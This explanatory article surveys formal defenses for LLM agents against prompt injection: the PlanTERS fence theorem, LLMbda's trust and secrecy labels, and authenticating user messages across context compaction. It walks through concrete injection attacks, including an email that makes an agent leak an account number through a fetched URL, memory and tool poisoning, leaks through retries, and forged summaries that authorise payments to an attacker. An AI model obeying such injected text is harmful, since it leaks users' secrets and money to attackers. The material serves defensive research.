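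PlanTERS instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Let A<sub>u</sub>(s) be what the attacker sees after sending text u to the real agent when the secret is s, and let R<sub>u</sub>(s) be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the real agent is relatively secure if, for any two secrets s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>,

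A<sub>u</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) ≠ A<sub>u</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) for some u ⟹ R<sub>v</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) ≠ R<sub>v</sub>(s<sub>2</sub>) for some v

An injection may therefore reveal a difference between two secrets only if some message to the reference agent would also have revealed it. If the assistant follows an instruction in an email to send the calendar, this doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker could have learned the same information by asking for a meeting. It would be a leak if the email also made the assistant send a password-reset code. The idea comes from research on Spectre, an attack on processors that run instructions ahead of time. In that research, the reference is a processor that runs instructions in order.

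Dongol points out that the definition has a weakness because it allows the text v to depend on the two secrets. Suppose an agent tells visitors whether they have guessed a four-digit code. For any two possible codes, a visitor can find out which is the real one by guessing either of them, so an injection that makes the agent reveal the whole code counts as relatively secure. Without the injection, an attacker might need 9,999 guesses to learn as much. A stricter version of the definition requires v to be chosen without knowing the secrets, and the main theorem below satisfies it.

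### Where the fence has to go

PlanTERS includes 25 small examples. In one, the Leaky Summariser, the agent's plan is to look up the user's account number, read an email and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages. The attacker's email tells the agent to fetch an address that contains the account number. If the model follows this instruction, the number appears in the attacker's server log. This is a leak because the reference agent never fetches anything.

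The Fenced Summariser has the same plan, but its monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email, which is called a fence. The model may still try to call the tool, but the monitor refuses the call and the attacker sees nothing.

A plan can also raise the fence itself, by locking the tool for sending messages. The lock works only if it comes early enough:

| When the plan locks the tool | What an injected call can send first |
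|---|---|
| After reading the email and then a secret | The secret |
| After reading the email but before the secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Before reading the email | Nothing |

A coding harness that cut off the network only when the agent opened a secrets file would have the flaw shown in the middle row, because the agent might already have private source code in its context or credentials in its environment variables.

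Some tasks require the agent to use a tool after it has read untrusted content, and one solution is to ask the user for approval. But if she approves a reply and the monitor then allows the next message regardless of its contents, an injected call can run before the planned one and send her private data. That call uses up the approval, so the reply she approved is never sent. A limit on the number of calls has the same weakness. If a pipeline agent may post only one comment, an injection can make it post the attacker's comment first.

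Approving the exact message is much safer. An injected call then goes through only if it would send the reply she approved, so an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages learns nothing more. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether her private data matches that reply, because the message would then leave one step early. This leak is usually tiny compared with losing the data. By the same reasoning, pre-approving every Python command, as many Claude Code users had done, is riskier than approving a single use of a tool, because the approval does not expire.

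### The fence theorem

The fence theorem generalises the Fenced Summariser. If the monitor withdraws every tool an injection can call when the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives any of them back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan is. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Each injection consists of a single tool call.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. Any schedule will do, and the calls may contain any secret, but the timing can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses.
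- The attacker sees the contents and order of the permitted calls, but not their exact timing or the refused calls.

The proof matches every run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it and the plan does not advance, so the reference agent can wait. Both agents then continue with the plan, and the attacker sees the same calls from each. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model doesn't keep following injections forever.

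The single-call condition matters because an injected program can do harm without calling a tool. In one example, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email back. The injected program replaces the stored email with the secret, so the plan sends the secret to the attacker. The fence can't block this call, because the plan needs it. Dongol proves that a fence works against whole programs if it also covers the sources the programs read from and the programs run in a sandbox that discards their changes. A coding agent can't discard all its changes, because the developer asked for them.

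The condition on timing is also unrealistic, because agents often react to a blocked action by trying something else. A complete fence would probably still work, since it blocks the later attempts too, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

The monitor can also block useful work. In a model of an attack that Invariant Labs reported in 2025, a user asks an agent to look at the issues in her public repository, and an attacker's issue tells the agent to publish private data in a pull request. If the monitor withdraws permission to open pull requests when the agent reads the first issue, the theorem applies and the attack fails. But the monitor then also blocks a pull request that the user may have wanted, such as one that fixes an issue.

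Relative security doesn't reflect this drawback, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tool. A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure, so someone has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

Taking away a permission can change the verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan sends the attacker a secret, and an injection can send the same secret by fetching a web page. The agent is relatively secure because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the monitor blocks the planned message, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret but the injected fetch still does, so the agent fails the test. The verdict measures what an injection adds to the plan's disclosures, so it can't be used to rank agents by how much they leak.

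Another difficulty is deciding when to give the tools back. The monitor can safely do so at the start of a new session only if nothing from the old one remains. In SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, a malicious page planted an instruction in the long-term memory, which ChatGPT loaded into later conversations. A coding agent that can edit its own rule file has the same problem. The harness could treat the rule file as untrusted, but it loads that file at the start of every session, so the monitor would take the tools away before the agent had done anything.

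### Why most coding agents fall outside the theorem

PlanTERS requires a plan that is fixed before the agent reads untrusted content. It excludes agents whose model chooses every call, such as Claude Code and Codex in normal use, because without a plan there is no reference agent to compare them with. It also excludes tools whose reply depends on the call. In its formal model, a call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, but coding agents run commands to read their output.

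Even with a fixed plan, relative security covers only leaks. If the planted test fixture leads the agent to replace the signing key, the attacker learns nothing during the run, so the agent can satisfy relative security even though the attack succeeds. The attacker might later use the forged tokens to steal data, but that would happen outside the system the theorem describes.

Dongol also lists tool poisoning as out of scope. In this attack, a connected server hides an instruction in a tool's description. An appendix does show how to model a simplified version. The description counts as untrusted content that the agent reads first, so the fence takes effect at once. Withdrawing only the malicious server's tools isn't enough, because the hidden instruction could be to misuse another server's tools.

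The theorem would suit an agent with a narrower job, such as reading new issues overnight and writing a private summary for the maintainers, because that agent needs no tool whose effects an outsider can see.

### Labels on values and conversations

The other project, LLMbda, doesn't need a fixed plan. It is a small programming language for writing agents, based on the lambda calculus, in which programs are built from functions. Garby, Gordon and Sands introduced it in February in *The LLMbda Calculus* and revised it in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026).

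As in FIDES, every value has a label for trust and secrecy, and the label carries over to anything computed from that value. The interpreter also adds the label of any condition that determined whether a step ran. Conversations with a model have labels too. Once a program sends an untrusted file to the model, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so is every later reply. If a reply contains code, the interpreter runs it under the same label, so everything the code produces is also untrusted.

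A program can clear a conversation or fork it, which creates a temporary copy. These two operations are enough to build CaMeL's quarantined model. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy and sends the untrusted text there. The answer is labelled untrusted, but the main conversation stays trusted. If the programmer forgets to fork, the main conversation becomes untrusted, and tools that require trusted input will reject any calls the model then makes.

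Tracking labels correctly is harder than it looks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter mishandles a kind of program that researchers have known about since the 1970s. In simplified form:

```
rich  = True
check = True
if balance > limit: check = False
if check: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich")
```

If the secret bank balance is above the limit, `check` becomes false and the program skips the next line. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when an assignment to it runs, so `rich` stays public and CaMeL allows the email. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The attacker can therefore learn whether the balance is above the limit from whether the email arrives. To prevent similar leaks through a conversation, LLMbda stops any program that tries to change a public conversation in a branch that depends on a secret.

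### Termination-insensitive and probabilistic

The main theorem about LLMbda is a form of noninterference. If two runs start with data that differ only in values an observer isn't allowed to see, the theorem limits how much the results visible to that observer may differ. This means that secrets don't affect public results, and that untrusted values, such as an attacker's text, don't affect results labelled trusted. The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including agents that run code written by the model.

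The theorem is probabilistic. It compares the probabilities of the results because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. It is also termination-insensitive, meaning that the hidden data may affect whether a program finishes. A program that the interpreter stops for breaking a rule counts as unfinished.

Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of a visible result q in the two cases. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, because the program may not finish. The theorem guarantees that

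Σ<sub>q</sub> max(μ(q), ν(q)) ≤ 1

Suppose that with one secret, a program prints A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time and otherwise doesn't finish. With another secret, it prints A 40% of the time, B 50% of the time and otherwise doesn't finish. The higher of the two probabilities for each output is 50% for A and 50% for B. These add up to exactly 100%, so the theorem allows this difference. If the program always finished, each output would need to have the same probability with both secrets.

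A program can thus leak information by stopping. A harness that notices the failure and retries might leak one bit per attempt, so 256 attempts could leak a 256-bit key. CaMeL has such a retry loop outside its interpreter, where it doesn't track labels. Garby and colleagues wrote their own agent, Randori, with the loop inside LLMbda. Randori tests its code on invented data until the code works, and only then runs it on the real data. This would be harder for a coding agent asked to find a bug, because it can't reproduce the bug in invented code before finding it.

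### What the verified interpreter covers

LLMbda's interpreter is a function in Lean, and Garby and colleagues proved that its results have exactly the probabilities used in the noninterference theorem. The theorem therefore applies to the interpreter, whereas researchers often prove a theorem about a mathematical model and programmers then write the software separately. So developers don't need a new proof for each agent, but they do have to label the data correctly and put checks in front of sensitive tools.

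The proof assumes that each reply from the model depends only on the conversation the program sends, and that the replies are otherwise independent. A memory feature that carried text from one conversation to another on the model provider's side would violate this assumption. The proof does not cover the compiler, the operating system, or the code that contacts the provider.

Tools are a bigger gap, because the theorem assumes that all data sources are part of the LLMbda program. In the tests, the bank was a simulation written in LLMbda, so the interpreter could track every value. It couldn't do this inside a real shell or web server, a limitation that Garby and colleagues acknowledge.

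The tests used three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attack, Randori completed 75% of tasks, while CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Attacks against Randori succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In two thirds of the runs, the user's task gave the agent no reason to make the calls that the attack needed, so planning before reading would normally have stopped the attack. The other 423 runs, which include both successful attacks, are a better test of the labels.

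In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could make the payment because LLMbda has an instruction called `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Randori's model can include this instruction in its plan before it reads any outside data. Removing `endorse` blocks the attack but also blocks legitimate requests of this kind. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, turning endorsement off reduced task completion from 75% to 62.5%.

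A second theorem shows that secrets can't affect a program's public results, apart from whether the program finishes, no matter how often the program endorses untrusted data or what that data contains. The theorem doesn't stop endorsed data from influencing trusted results.

### Endorsing a patch

In the running example, every patch is untrusted, as it was under CaMeL. The first theorem permits a patch containing the attacker's signing key and guarantees only that the key can't affect anything still labelled trusted. Requiring trusted text for every file edit would block that patch, but it would again block all repairs.

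The harness could instead let the agent write untrusted patches in a separate working copy. The agent could edit and test freely there, and a patch would need endorsement only when it left that copy, for example when someone merged it into the main branch. The security of the merged code would depend on the person or program that endorsed the patch.

If the agent's plan endorses the patch in advance, as Randori's plan endorsed the bill, nobody has checked the patch. Garby and colleagues say such an endorsement records trust the user has already delegated. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has arguably chosen to trust that file, but a developer who wants a test fixed has hardly chosen to trust every comment and fixture in the repository.

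Endorsement is safer when the value must come from a short, fixed list. With n possible values, one endorsement gives the attacker at most log<sub>2</sub> n bits of influence. If the list of token lifetimes contained only 5, 10 and 15 minutes, an attacker could choose among them but couldn't set 30 days. Garby and colleagues suggest this design but haven't formally proved the bound. Like FIDES's constrained answers, a fixed list can't cover a whole patch. For the rest of the patch, the developer would have to review the code or run tests from a source the attacker can't change. Neither theorem shows whether such a check is good enough.

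An attacker may plant an `endorse` instruction in the repository, but any code the model writes after reading untrusted text runs under an untrusted label, so its endorsements have no effect. This protection fails if the program has already endorsed the text. To prevent this, the program can mark each endorsed value and refuse to endorse anything derived from it.

For coding agents, the secrecy guarantee may be more useful. If the harness labels the developer's keys as secret, the agent can't put them in a public comment, even after it has endorsed a malicious patch. But the test suite is an ordinary Python program, and LLMbda can't follow labels through it. The harness would have to assume that the test output contains everything the tests could read. If that included the keys, the output would be secret and the agent couldn't post it publicly. Running the tests in a sandbox without the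 keys would avoid this, so an agent with a verified interpreter would still need the sandbox.

Other researchers check model-written code with the compilers of existing languages. Garby and colleagues discuss TypeGuard, which uses Haskell, and TACIT, which uses Scala. These compilers have been used far more than a new interpreter, but neither system has a machine-checked theorem about the complete agent. Like some other defenses, TypeGuard also reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, from 15 of 21 Slack tasks to 8 with its policies turned on.

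### A summary in the user's place

Systems such as Progent derive an agent's permissions from the user's request and implicitly assume that text in the user role really came from the user. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the harness can break this assumption in a long session.

When a conversation grows too long, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. Claude Code inserts this summary as a user message, and so does Codex when it compacts locally. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the two products, and each time the summary ended up where a system like Progent would look for the user's request.

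In their example, a user asks a banking agent how much she spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent refuses the payment because answering her question doesn't require one. The harness then compacts the conversation, and the summary lists the refused payment as unfinished work. When Progent next derives its permissions, it reads the summary and allows one transfer, to the attacker's account, and it enforces that permission correctly.

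As shipped, Progent derives its policy once per session, so it avoids this attack. But with that fixed policy, the agent completed only 12% of later tasks, so Fei and colleagues changed Progent to derive a new policy for each request, which raised completion to 68%. A developer who kept one CapScope session open for several jobs could face the same choice.

A better summariser solves only part of the problem. The strongest models usually marked injected instructions as suspicious but seldom marked false data. In one test, the user had stated whom to pay, and an attacker's notice gave a different account number as fact. When the user later asked to pay the rent, the policy based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. A policy based on the user's own words never allowed that payment.

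Fei and colleagues also prove a limit for any system that sees only text and not who wrote it. Let p<sub>L</sub> be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record and p<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

p<sub>L</sub> − p<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV

where TV, the total variation distance introduced earlier, measures how different the text looks in the two cases. If a forged record looks exactly like a genuine one, TV is 0 and the system must accept both equally often.

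LLMbda's labels would help here, because a summary of a conversation that contains untrusted text is itself untrusted. Fei and colleagues' solution is simpler to add to an existing harness. It attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the messages unchanged through compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the system that sets permissions receives only the tagged messages. If any message is missing, altered or out of order, that system grants no permissions. An attacker who tampers with the stored messages can therefore stop the agent from working but can't gain permissions.

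In 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions with this protection, no attack succeeded while the agent was working from the summary. The protection also withstood eight adaptive attacks. But when a user relies on a document for the account number, as with Randori's bill, the harness can't use her messages to check whether the document is genuine, so it would also have to authenticate the document's source.
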